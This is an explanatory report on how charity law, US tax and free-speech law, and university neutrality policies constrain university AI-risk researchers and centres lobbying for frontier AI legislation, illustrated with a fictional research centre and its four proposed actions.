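# Advocacy on AI risk by university researchers: charity law, lobbying limits and institutional neutrality

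## How universities are regulated and what AI legislation is at stake

University researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often form views about the law. They study how AI systems could do harm on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of their work concerns "frontier" models, the most capable systems, which only a few companies can afford to train. If researchers conclude that these models need outside inspection, or that nobody should build the next generation, the obvious next step is to tell legislators. Whether they may do so in their university's name depends on UK charity law, US tax law, grant conditions and university policies on when to take a side, none of which were written with AI in mind.

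### What charitable status brings and what it demands

Most universities in England are charities, and private universities in the United States have a similar status. An English charity exists only for purposes that the law accepts as charitable and for the benefit of the public. A university's purposes are usually education, learning and research.

Charitable status is worth a great deal of money. *Exempt charities (CC23)*, from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lists relief from income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax, exemption from inheritance tax, and relief from business rates on buildings. In the United States, organisations under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are largely exempt from federal income tax, and their donors may deduct gifts from their own taxable income. The deduction matters a good deal to an AI risk centre funded by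 philanthropy. Charities also enjoy more public trust than companies and pressure groups, though the Charity Commission thinks this trust has declined. In *Educational charities must behave charitably* (2019) it cited its own research suggesting that the public no longer gave charities as institutions the benefit of the doubt.

In return, a university gives up some freedom over its money. *Regulatory advice 5* (2018), published by the Office for Students, the regulator of higher education in England, explains the limits. The members of a university's governing body are its charity trustees, who have general control of the charity and legal responsibility for it. They must apply its funds and assets only to its charitable purposes, and they should be able to explain how a spending decision advances, for example, education. The duty covers all the university's money, including private gifts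 and public grants. A foundation's gift for work on AI policy therefore becomes charity money, and the trustees are still bound by their duty even if the donor would gladly have financed a political campaign.

### Who supervises whom

Most English universities are "exempt charities". They do not register with the Charity Commission and it does not regulate them directly, but they must still obey charity law. Their "principal regulator" is the Office for Students, which must do all it reasonably can to promote the trustees' compliance.

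The Office for Students cannot itself investigate a breach of charity law, as it states in *Exempt charities* (2025), its guide for universities. The Charity Commission can, but section 46 of the *Charities Act 2011* bars it from opening an inquiry into an exempt charity unless the principal regulator has requested one.

If someone complains that a university centre has turned into a campaign group, the Office for Students can demand information from the university and then decide whether to ask the Commission for an inquiry. If it asks, the Commission may call for documents, take evidence on oath, and use protective powers that include suspending trustees and freezing bank accounts. If it doesn't, the Commission still has a few powers that need only consultation, such as ordering the university to hand over documents. A complaint is more likely than routine monitoring to prompt action, because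 the Office for Students has dropped many of the disclosures its predecessor required and so gets little routine information that would reveal such a centre.

According to the Charity Commission, an exempt charity with a principal regulator needs consent from the Commission or a court before it spends money on preparing or promoting a bill in Parliament. "Promoting" is the technical term for sponsoring a private bill, so a letter supporting someone else's bill probably falls outside the rule. A centre that plans to pay lawyers to draft a bill for a sympathetic MP should ask for consent before it spends anything.

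The exemption does not cover Oxford's colleges, the colleges and halls of Cambridge and Durham, students' unions or Welsh universities. An academic may therefore work in a Cambridge department, which the Office for Students regulates, and hold a fellowship at a college that the Charity Commission regulates directly. Scotland has no exempt category, so its universities are on the Scottish Charity Register and the Office of the Scottish Charity Regulator supervises them directly.

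American universities do not have two regulators that work together in this way. A private university is a 501(c)(3) organisation and answers on tax matters to the Internal Revenue Service, which enforces limits on lobbying and a ban on taking part in election campaigns. A public university is an arm of a state and answers to its governing board and the state legislature, subject to any rules the state has on lobbying by its own institutions. Some public universities also hold 501(c)(3) recognition, so a centre director there has to ask the university's lawyers which rules apply.

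### Why a research centre is not a separate body

A university is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It gets this status from a royal charter, a statute or its registration as a company. A research centre is normally a name that the university gives to some of its staff and projects, not a separate legal person, and a committee can create or close it. The university employs the researchers, signs the grant agreements and owns the letterhead.

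The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity, takes donations through its page on the University of Cambridge's giving site. A university list of the centre's members includes a deputy director, senior research associates, research affiliates and a visiting fellow, some of whom may have no employment contract with the university. Being a member of a centre does not in itself give someone authority to speak for it.

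A university research centre usually has no legal existence of its own, so a letter it signs is a letter from the university, and its spending on lobbying is the university's spending. The university's trustees are responsible for the letter even if none of them has read it. Some institutes that carry a university's name are separate companies or charities. In England, though, a charity closely connected with an exempt university is itself exempt, so separate incorporation does not necessarily mean having a new regulator.

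The limits on a centre's advocacy come from four sources. Charity or tax law restricts how the university as a whole may use its money and name. Funders' terms restrict what a particular grant may pay for. University policy sets out who may speak for the institution and, at universities that have adopted neutrality, the subjects on which it stays silent. Employment rules govern what individual academics may do during and outside working hours, and protect their freedom to say controversial things.

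### The laws that researchers want to change

In the United States, most of the law on frontier AI so far comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. Other states may follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who withdrew a similar bill earlier in the year and plans to bring it back.

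Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and much of the federal debate has been about whether to override state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. A White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement followed, but none of the three is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

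The most developed federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that the California and New York laws cover. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would instead use "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The rewrite would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November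 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on advanced models, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This requirement is the closest thing in Congress to a licensing system. The Trump administration opposes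 this approach, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Lau and colleagues found that incoming committee chairs were promising to investigate AI companies. Those majorities are short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto, so any strong frontier law still needs Trump's signature or a good many Republican votes. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so a sponsor will have to reintroduce each of these proposals in January under a new number. Sanders intends to do so, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

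The British government has no frontier AI bill before Parliament. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A few days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*) but did not commit to a frontier law. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account of his evidence, lists mostly diplomatic and administrative measures: an international "Manchester Compact" through the G20, a cabinet committee, and an offer to test companies' models. In it, the government promises to pass only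 one bill, on cyber security in essential services and data centres.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a backbench bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP argue briefly for a new law but seldom leads to one. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). British researchers who want binding rules on frontier models therefore need to persuade ministers and, apart from Sobel's bill, have little draft legislation to comment on.

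### A fictional centre and four things it might do

The fictional Larkfield Centre for AI Risk illustrates these rules. It has a director and nine researchers, is not a separate legal entity, and is funded by a government research grant, a private foundation and small donations. One version of the centre is part of an English university that is an exempt charity, and the other is part of a private American university. Its staff believe that frontier models are dangerous and that the law is too weak, and they are considering four actions.

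1. The licensing report. The centre would publish a study of how governments license nuclear plants and medicines, ending with a recommendation that nobody should train or release a frontier model without a licence. The report names no bill. In the United States it would nonetheless contradict current executive policy and land close to the Sanders and Casar proposal.

2. The committee evidence. A legislative committee is looking into AI safety incidents. The centre would send it a written submission, and the director would appear in person to answer questions.

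3. The bill letter. The centre would write on its own letterhead, urging legislators to pass a named bill: Sobel's in the English version, the successor to the FRONTIER Act in the American one. The American letter carries a practical trap, because an endorsement of H.R. 9925 in August would have backed a bill that restrained the states, and the same endorsement after Trahan's rewrite would back something close to the opposite. When the Sanders bill appeared, a Google DeepMind engineer who supported it said that he was not speaking for his employer, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A letter from the centre itself leaves no room for that disclaimer.

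4. The write-in drive. The centre would put a page on its website, and a notice in its newsletter, asking members of the public to write to their MP or member of Congress in favour of the same bill. The page would supply a draft letter and a box for the reader's postcode.

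## Deciding who is speaking: the researcher, the centre or the university

The first thing to settle is who is speaking, because most of the rules in this area bind institutions and leave their employees wide freedom. If Larkfield's director wrote the bill letter at home on plain paper and signed it as a private citizen, the limits that charity law and American tax law place on a university's advocacy would not apply. They would apply if the director printed the same letter on the centre's letterhead, because the university would then be writing to Parliament or Congress.

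Deciding early who is speaking also saves work, because a researcher who signs an open letter in her own name usually needs neither the trustees' approval nor a lobbying calculation. She is still bound by her employment contract and duties of confidentiality, and she can speak only for herself. Charity trustees must not let staff use the charity to promote their personal political views.

### The signs that decide attribution

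No single test separates a personal statement from an institutional one. The most important factors are whether someone with authority over the university's name or money approved the statement and whether a reasonable reader would take it as the institution's. These can conflict. For example, if a director uses the centre's letterhead without permission, recipients will still read the letter as the centre's.

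A job title alone is weak evidence that an academic is speaking for an institution. Academics sign petitions with their post and university so that readers can judge their expertise, and most readers understand this. A director's title needs more care because directors do sometimes speak for their centres, but the surrounding words usually show whether they are doing so. A signatory who writes "Director, Larkfield Centre" after their name is identifying themselves, while one who writes "for the Larkfield Centre" or "we at Larkfield" is claiming the centre's support.

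People expect to find official statements on letterhead, the centre's website and its social media accounts, so these are strong signs that the centre or university is speaking. A university email address is a much weaker sign because academics use it for nearly everything, though a message to the centre's whole mailing list is closer to letterhead.

Staff time matters even though readers can't see it. If two Larkfield researchers spend a fortnight of paid time drafting the director's "personal" letter, the university has paid for it, whoever signs it. Academic working hours are loosely defined, and nobody is likely to object if someone takes ten minutes to read and sign a petition. Organising the petition from a grant-funded post is more likely to be a problem.

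A press release is the university's own publication. The press office can report that a researcher has called for licensing, quoting her by name, without adopting her view. But a headline such as "Larkfield calls for licensing of frontier AI" attributes the call to the university, so researchers should ask to see the headline as well as the quotation.

A disclaimer helps when it is otherwise unclear who is speaking, and English universities can require one. The Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 24* (2025), the regulator's guidance on free speech, gives the example of a college that forbids staff to post "unnecessarily critical" material about it and then warns a professor who attacks its employment practices. The college has probably broken the law, but a policy that only required staff to make clear that their posts are their own views would probably have been lawful. A disclaimer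 can do little to make a letter personal if it is on official paper, signed "on behalf of" the centre and promoted by the press office.

### What English law protects

The main protection for individual speech in England is the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023. According to *Freedom of speech in universities* (Lewis, 2026), a briefing for MPs, the Labour government paused the Act after the 2024 election and then brought its core duties into force on 1 August 2025. The Act has no practical effect in Wales or Scotland, where higher education is devolved and researchers rely on other legislation.

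Under the Act, a university's governing body must take "reasonably practicable" steps to secure lawful speech for its staff, students, members and visiting speakers. For academic staff this includes academic freedom, which means they can question received wisdom and put forward new ideas and controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs, their privileges at the university, or their chances of promotion or another post there. The older definition, from the Education Reform Act 1988, covered only jobs and privileges.

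The definition of academic staff covers anyone the university employs or otherwise engages to teach or do research, so a Larkfield postdoc on a one-year contract has the same academic freedom as a professor. The centre's communications officer has freedom of speech but not academic freedom in the statutory sense. The status of unpaid affiliates is less clear, because they may have no contract for work, and whether they are "members" of the university depends on its constitution.

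The Office for Students suggests that universities work through three stages when a decision might affect someone's speech. They first ask whether the speech is lawful, and a university's own contracts and codes cannot make it unlawful. They then look for reasonably practicable steps to secure the speech, and take them. If they interfere with it, even by moving an event to another building, they must also show that the interference has a legal basis and is proportionate.

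Suppose a Larkfield researcher writes a newspaper article supporting Sobel's bill, and a technology company that sponsors the university's computing department complains. The company's disapproval is likely to be irrelevant to what the university should do, because the regulator takes that view of the opinions of donors, lobbyists and governments, and of damage to the university's reputation. A university may still limit the time, place and manner of speech. In another of the regulator's examples, a university disciplines a mathematics lecturer for spending his lectures on politics but takes no action over his social media posts, and has probably acted lawfully.

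Bates Wells (2026), a law firm that advises charities, points out that the Charity Commission expects trustees to consider their charity's reputation, and that their most basic duty is to pursue its aims. Under the free speech guidance, however, both are irrelevant to deciding which steps are reasonably practicable. The Office for Students accepts that charity law can be a factor in trustees' decisions, but thinks it "very unlikely" that reputation would outweigh academic freedom or staff's freedom of speech. Bates Wells would like the two regulators to agree a coordinated position.

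The conflict is less serious for AI risk researchers than it looks, provided they know who is speaking. The duty protects people, but it does not obviously give anyone a right to use the university's name. Trustees who could hardly stop the director from sending a personal letter can therefore still refuse to let Larkfield send one. They should be even-handed, because the regulator expects restrictions on the manner of speech to be neutral. A university that allows its letterhead on letters welcoming AI investment but refuses it for letters urging a ban is choosing between viewpoints.

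Universities also have to be careful how they distance themselves from staff. In another example, a newspaper campaigns for a researcher's dismissal over a paper on Shakespeare. After two weeks the vice-chancellor replies that her views "do not represent the views of" the university, and praises Britain's literary heritage. The Office for Students thinks this may have undermined the researcher, partly because the statement came late and did not rule out punishing her. It prefers a prompt statement that staff may express any lawful view, with no comment on the view itself. It is therefore better for the researcher to give a disclaimer at the start than for the university to issue one after a row.

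### The Sussex judgment

The Office for Students lost the strongest test so far of its approach as regulator. After student protests in 2021 over Kathleen Stock, a gender-critical professor at the University of Sussex, it investigated the university's policies, chiefly its trans and non-binary equality statement. In March 2025 it fined the university £585,000. On 29 April 2026 Mrs Justice Lieven ruled for the university, quashing the findings of breach as well as the fine, according to *When regulators overstep* by the law firm HSF Kramer. The regulator will not appeal, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. The court did not rule on how Sussex had treated Stock.

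According to the official summary, the High Court decided *The University of Sussex v The Office for Students* (2026) on several separate grounds. The regulator could use the registration condition on free speech only against a university's "governing documents", and the equality statement was not one. It had also misunderstood "freedom of speech within the law", because it relied on the statement's restriction of lawful speech although its own guidance accepted that some such restrictions are justified. It had failed to read the statement as a whole or to take proper account of Sussex's free speech code.

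Two further grounds concerned the regulator's conduct. It never considered whether Sussex had already put the problems right, and it had made up its mind in advance. The judge pointed to its strategy of finding a test case that would "send a strong signal", and its refusal to hold settlement talks unless Sussex accepted every alleged breach. However, Sussex accepted that one statement in the 2018 version of its policy broke the condition, and the court rejected its argument that part of the case was for the university's Visitor to decide, an office with an old jurisdiction over internal disputes.

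The ruling on academic freedom matters most to individual researchers. The regulator had reasoned that the equality policy infringed staff's academic freedom because those who broke it could face disciplinary proceedings. The High Court disagreed, holding that being in jeopardy of losing one's job does not include being at risk of disciplinary proceedings or other detriments. The judge was applying the older definition of academic freedom, which left out promotion. A Larkfield researcher whose article triggers an investigation therefore can't assume that the investigation breaches her academic freedom, though she has a better claim under the 2023 Act if she loses a promotion because of it.

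She may also have a claim under the wider duty to secure free speech. When the Office for Students revised its guidance in August 2026, it kept the example of a professor whose lawful speech at a protest leads to a long and pointless inquiry, and still concluded that the university had probably broken its duty. According to the higher education policy publication Wonkhe (2026), the regulator removed a sentence describing the investigation itself as a punishment. The university's fault is now its failure to dismiss a hopeless complaint quickly. Wonkhe calls the revision a patch because most of the 54 examples are unchanged and the regulator has not re-examined them under the corrected test. The examples are still useful evidence of how the regulator thinks, but a researcher in a dispute should argue from the Act first.

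### Complaining to the regulator

Researchers cannot sue under the Act, because the government decided not to bring that part into force. Since 1 September 2026 they have had a free complaints scheme instead. It covers past and present staff, applicants for academic posts, visiting speakers and non-student members at universities and at Oxford and Cambridge colleges (Office for Students, *OfS launches freedom of speech complaints scheme*, 2026). Someone with both a university post and a college fellowship needs to work out which institution restricted her speech.

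Before using the Office for Students' free speech complaints scheme, a complainant normally has to finish the university's own procedure or wait until 90 days after starting it, according to the regulator's guide, *Free speech complaints*. She must also show that she suffered some adverse consequence, which need not be financial, and the scheme does not cover anything that happened before it opened (Browne Jacobson, *OfS launches free speech complaints scheme ahead of 1 September opening*, 2026). The regulator expects to finish most reviews within six months, though it admits in *OfS publishes rules and updates guidance ahead of freedom of speech complaints* that the timetable is untested.

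If it upholds a complaint, the regulator can recommend compensation or the reinstatement of a research programme. Its recommendations are not binding, but Wonkhe notes that ignoring them can lead to regulatory action. Wonkhe also says the regulator can charge the university for the cost of deciding the case and will normally name the university whatever the result. Neither side can appeal on the merits. New registration conditions in April 2027 will let the regulator intervene directly when a university breaches the Act. These rules give a university good reason to hesitate before disciplining a researcher for a personal letter about AI, but they give very little help to a director who wants the centre itself to sign a letter.

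### What American law protects

In the United States, legal protection for a professor's speech depends on her employer. The First Amendment applies to state universities because they are part of government. It gives a professor at a private university no claim against her employer, so she relies on her contract and the faculty handbook.

Many handbooks borrow from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges agreed on jointly. Under the statement, professors who speak or write as citizens should be free from institutional censorship and discipline. In return, they should be accurate, show restraint, and make every effort to indicate that they are not speaking for the institution. The American Association of University Professors later said that an opinion expressed as a citizen is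 not a ground for dismissal unless it clearly shows that the professor is unfit for the post.

Courts can enforce these promises. In 2018 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Marquette University, a private institution, had broken its contract with the political scientist John McAdams by suspending him over a blog post. The American Larkfield is also at a private university, so its staff should check the handbook before constitutional law.

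At a state university, a researcher's constitutional position is better but less certain. Public employees have a right to speak as citizens on matters of public concern, and courts weigh that right against the employer's interest in running its services. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), which concerned a Los Angeles prosecutor's internal memo, the Supreme Court held that the right does not cover statements that employees make as part of their official duties. This is awkward for academics, because a state university pays its AI policy researchers to write about AI policy.

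The majority in *Garcetti* left open whether its rule applies to scholarship and teaching. Some federal appeals courts have since decided that it doesn't. In 2011 the Fourth Circuit protected the political columns of Mike Adams, a criminologist in North Carolina. It rejected the trial court's holding that he had turned them into official speech by listing them in an application for promotion. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, protected a professor's pamphlet on reorganising his school even though he had written it as part of his job.

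The academic exception has limits. In 2008 the Seventh Circuit held that a Wisconsin engineering professor was speaking as an employee when he complained about his university's handling of a grant. Centre directors do a lot of similar administrative work. The safest course at a state university is to make the statement clearly as a citizen, outside the job, and to keep the exception as a fallback.

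### Professors who also lead outside bodies

Several prominent AI risk researchers have set up organisations separate from their universities. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In March 2023 the institute published, in its own name and not MIT's, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop safer AI systems.

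An organisation's legal form matters more than its name in deciding who is speaking, as Stuart Russell's roles show. His Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of the University of California, Berkeley, so its official statements are Berkeley's. He has also led the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a separate body that can take its own positions.

A separate organisation helps only if the professor keeps the two roles apart in practice. It needs its own board, bank account, website and staff. The professor should use one title for each statement and should not use the university's assistants or mailing lists for the outside work. That work usually has to be declared to the university and may be limited to a set number of days. Journalists will often write "MIT professor" anyway, which is awkward but does not make the statement MIT's.

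Academics also take sides as individuals. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols. That August, Bengio and Russell, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote in support of it. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech signed open letters against it. The University of California had staff on both sides, so readers were unlikely to take either position as the university's own. But a letter signed by most of one centre's staff can look like the centre's position, even if each of them signs as an individual.

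### Two ways it goes wrong

The first mistake usually happens on a web form, such as one a campaign group uses to collect signatures for Sobel's bill. Larkfield's director fills in the box for "organisation", and the group lists the centre as a supporting organisation. The university now appears to have endorsed the bill without its trustees knowing. The director should ask the group to move the signature to its list of individuals, get the correction in writing, and tell the university before someone else does. The university can reasonably object to the unauthorised use of its name, but it would have a weak case for punishing the director for supporting the bill.

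The other mistake is often made by a colleague trying to help. A researcher publishes a newspaper article headlined "Why I support a ban on superintelligence", and the centre's web editor puts it at the top of the home page. The article expressed a personal view, but under the centre's logo, with no explanation, it looks like Larkfield's policy. A plain list of everything staff have published in the press, including pieces that contradict each other, would record their work with much less risk. Some universities also have neutrality policies, which may or may not bind a centre.

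### Checks before signing an open letter

1. Read the final text, including any sentence asking readers to contact legislators. Organisers sometimes change the wording, so ask to see later versions.

2. Find out whether the organiser wants individuals or organisations. If it wants the centre, stop and ask the university who can approve that.

3. Check your employment contract, any confidentiality agreement and the terms of the grant that pays your salary.

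4. Write your own signature line, for example: "Reader in Computer Science, University of X. Signed in a personal capacity; affiliation given for identification only." If the form has no room for the second part, ask the organiser to print it above the list of names.

5. Sign in your own time, and leave the centre's staff, mailing list and social media accounts out of it.

6. If you run the centre, tell your head of department beforehand. This is a courtesy, not a request for permission, and it means that the press office will not be caught out.

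7. Look at the published list, keep a copy, and get any mistake corrected that day.

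## Approving a campaign under UK charity law

If Larkfield wants to speak as a centre, the university has to approve it. English charity law gives universities more room to campaign than many academics assume. The best account of the rules is the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022), known as CC9. The Commission wrote it partly because it had found some charities too cautious and inclined to censor themselves. The same law binds universities that are exempt charities, so their trustees can use CC9 as a procedure. They identify what kind of activity the centre is proposing, answer a short series of questions, and record the answers.

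### Campaigning, political activity and political purpose

The Charity Commission's definition of campaigning covers raising awareness, trying to change public attitudes, and pressing governments and others to obey existing laws. Political activity is action to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of a public body, so defending a law against repeal counts. Public bodies include local councils, NHS trusts, the European Union and foreign governments. The English Larkfield would therefore be engaging in political activity if it wrote to the US Congress about the FRONTIER Act, just as if it wrote to Westminster.

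A public lecture on how frontier models fail is campaigning at most, but if the speaker ends by asking the audience, on the centre's behalf, to press for Sobel's bill, the centre has engaged in political activity.

A charity may campaign and carry out political activity, but it can't have a political purpose, which means an aim of furthering a party's interests or of securing or opposing a change in law or policy. A charity's purposes must benefit the public, and for constitutional reasons neither the courts nor the Charity Commission can rule on whether a new law would do so. They therefore couldn't judge whether a body that existed to obtain one benefited the public.

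A charity can support or oppose a bill if it reasonably expects this to help deliver its purposes. It can use most of the methods open to other lobbyists, such as meeting ministers, briefing MPs for a debate and asking its supporters to help. The Charity Commission describes the Carers (Equal Opportunities) Act 2004 as the direct result of lobbying by charities. But the Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, while it would accept an environmental charity that tried to change the government's airports policy as one part of its work.

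### Working through the decision

Trustees should first check the university's governing document, usually a charter, a statute or articles of association, for any restriction on campaigning. They don't need an express power to campaign. They should also copy out the university's purposes from the document word for word, because a line in the strategic plan about serving society is not a charitable purpose.

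They then ask whether the change in the law would support those purposes, which is the hardest question for an AI risk centre.

If the trustees find a link, they need reasonable grounds for thinking the activity will work. The Charity Commission accepts that some campaigns fail, and that a campaign may succeed in raising public awareness even if the law stays the same. But trustees must be ready to answer a critic who says the change was never likely. Larkfield would struggle to do that if its objective were the passage of Sobel's bill, which the government has declined to support. "Persuade the minister to consult on researchers' access to frontier models by next summer" is a better objective, because it is achievable and the trustees will know whether it has been achieved.

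The trustees should count the cost in staff time as well as cash, and ask whether a cheaper activity, such as a seminar for officials, would work as well. They should also consider the donor's motives, because the Commission warns that, very occasionally, a donor has an ulterior motive unconnected with the charity's work. An AI company, for instance, might like a licensing system that kept out smaller rivals. The trustees can properly consider the risk to the university's reputation too, because the university is deciding what to say itself. Reputation carries little weight when a university considers restricting an academic's own speech.

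A campaign also needs an end date, because one that could run indefinitely starts to look like a political purpose, but the rule is flexible. In one of the Commission's examples, a charity that preserves an English village puts all its resources into fighting a large development without knowing how long the fight will last. This is acceptable because the trustees have considered the risks and will keep reviewing the decision. Larkfield could stop at the end of the parliamentary session, when a backbench bill that has not passed normally falls.

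The university must not support a party or a candidate, though it may support a policy that a party also supports. The Charity Commission's shorter guide, *Political activity and campaigning by charities*, advises charities to seek to engage equally with all the major parties. One meeting with Sobel, a Labour MP, is no problem, but people could reasonably doubt the centre's neutrality if it only ever briefed Labour MPs. Ahead of the May 2026 elections, the Commission's *Charities and campaigning* (2026) reminded charities that they may attack a party's policies, even passionately, but not the party itself, and should avoid attacks on people's character. The rules are stricter once an election has been called.

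Finally, somebody has to write it down. If a campaign goes badly wrong, the Charity Commission will look at what the trustees could reasonably have known and whether their decision fell within the range open to a reasonable body of trustees. A governing body can delegate approval to a committee or a senior officer, but it keeps the responsibility. The minute can be short:

"The committee approves a campaign asking ministers to include access for university researchers in any bill on frontier AI. Access would support the university's research. The centre may spend 15 staff days and £2,000, will offer briefings to all the main parties, and will stop or report back by 31 July. The committee considered a seminar for officials and thought it less likely to succeed. The main risk is that readers will think the university supports a ban on advanced AI, so the campaign letter will say that the university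 takes no position on one."

### Linking AI legislation to education and research

A charity can campaign only to further its own purposes, so one that rehomes stray animals can't campaign for human rights overseas. A university's purposes are much broader, but they are still usually limited to education, learning and research. Larkfield's staff want a licensing law because they think frontier models could kill a great many people, but preventing deaths is not one of the university's purposes. Its trustees need either a different argument or a further step that connects this one to those purposes.

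The best argument is that a licensing law could improve the conditions for research. Larkfield's researchers can't properly study models they can't inspect, and the law could oblige developers to open their models to independent researchers, publish safety tests and report incidents. The Charity Commission accepts that a charity may comment on public issues that affect how it can carry out its work, as well as those that relate directly to its purposes. But this argument supports only the clauses on access or publication, and the university gains little from a bill without them.

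A pause on training is harder to defend in this way. Its supporters can argue that it would give safety researchers time to understand existing models before developers built the next ones. But a pause would also stop some research, perhaps including work that the university's own computer scientists do with industry. The trustees have to consider the whole university, and a centre director may not be the best judge of how a pause would affect other departments.

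A university could also argue that a campaign would improve public understanding of AI, which is a form of education. CC9 gives this argument some support. In one passage, the Commission allows campaigns for a change in the law where the change itself would support the charity's purposes. In another, it allows a charity to support a bill if doing so can reasonably be expected to help deliver those purposes. Under the second, looser wording, a campaign that taught the public a lot about AI might qualify even if the law did nothing for education. But this is a weak basis for a letter supporting a bill. The Commission's checklist for trustees includes the question of what else could achieve the same objective, and a lecture series would teach people more without asking them to support a bill. Courts have also refused to treat some one-sided material as education.

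The remaining argument is that safety is a general good. A catastrophe that killed everyone would end all study and teaching, so preventing one serves every charitable purpose. The Commission considered a similar argument on a smaller scale when a charity for helping young people to establish themselves in life paid for a newspaper advertisement for an anti-war demonstration. War is bad for young people, but the Commission treated the spending as a breach of trust because the link with the charity's purpose was too distant.

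The Commission asks how closely a campaign relates to the charity's purposes. Larkfield's staff could reply that extinction is different in kind, and that they know far more about AI than the youth charity did about war. This is a serious moral argument, but neither the size of a danger nor the staff's expertise makes a campaign more relevant to those purposes. If the argument met the test, every university could also campaign on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

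No court or regulator seems to have ruled on how AI legislation relates to a university's purposes, and trustees have a good deal of discretion. Under current guidance, they have a sound case for campaigning on access, testing and incident reports, a weak case for campaigning for a licensing system as a whole, and a weaker one for a pause or a ban.

### A charity founded to reduce catastrophic risk

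A separate charity could avoid much of this difficulty. Saving lives is a charitable purpose under the Charities Act 2011, and a charity set up to protect people from large-scale disasters could easily explain why it wanted frontier models licensed.

Its problem would instead be that lobbying could take over. The Charity Commission would refuse to register an organisation founded to protect life by preventing all abortions, because only a change in the law could achieve that. Courts took the same view of a body that campaigned to end all animal experiments. A charity "to prevent the development of superintelligence" would probably fail for the same reason, since it is hard to see how anyone could do that without legislation. A charity to reduce the risks of advanced AI has a better chance if it also does research, trains engineers or advises companies on safety. It could then spend most of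 its money campaigning on a bill for a year or two, as the village charity did with its planning fight.

Universities hardly need to worry about this. Even if Larkfield spent its entire budget on lobbying, the university would still mainly be teaching students. But the university's trustees would have to show that the centre's spending supported education or research.

### The centre's four proposals

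The licensing report is the easiest to approve because comparing how governments license nuclear plants and medicines is research, and publishing research is part of a university's job. The recommendation at the end adds a political element, and the next section discusses how much political content research can include. If the centre later posts the report to every MP with a covering letter asking for legislation, the mailing is political activity and needs a separate decision.

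The committee evidence should also pass. The Charity Commission expressly allows charities to give MPs and peers information about the effects of a bill. A select committee has members from several parties and has asked for the information, which helps with neutrality. Much of Larkfield's submission would describe its findings. If it also asks for a new law, that part is political activity, but it costs little and is closely linked to the research. A university could sensibly give centre directors standing permission to submit evidence based on their own research.

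The bill letter, by contrast, is plainly political activity. Sobel's bill would ban artificial superintelligence without any obvious benefit to the university's teaching or research, and it is unlikely to pass. The trustees could refuse to approve the letter, or they could approve a narrower one to ministers about access for researchers, along the lines of the minute above. The director remains free to support the bill personally.

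The write-in drive has the same weak link to the university's purposes and a higher public profile. CC9 allows a charity to give the public material to send to MPs if it can show, when asked, that it made a considered decision and had a reason for choosing that material. The method is therefore lawful, and a disability charity might use it every year. The problem is the message Larkfield would be asking people to send. A web page that explained the bill and gave the main arguments for and against it would be education, and readers who wanted to contact their MP could find out how to do so themselves.

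### Joining coalitions and putting pressure on companies

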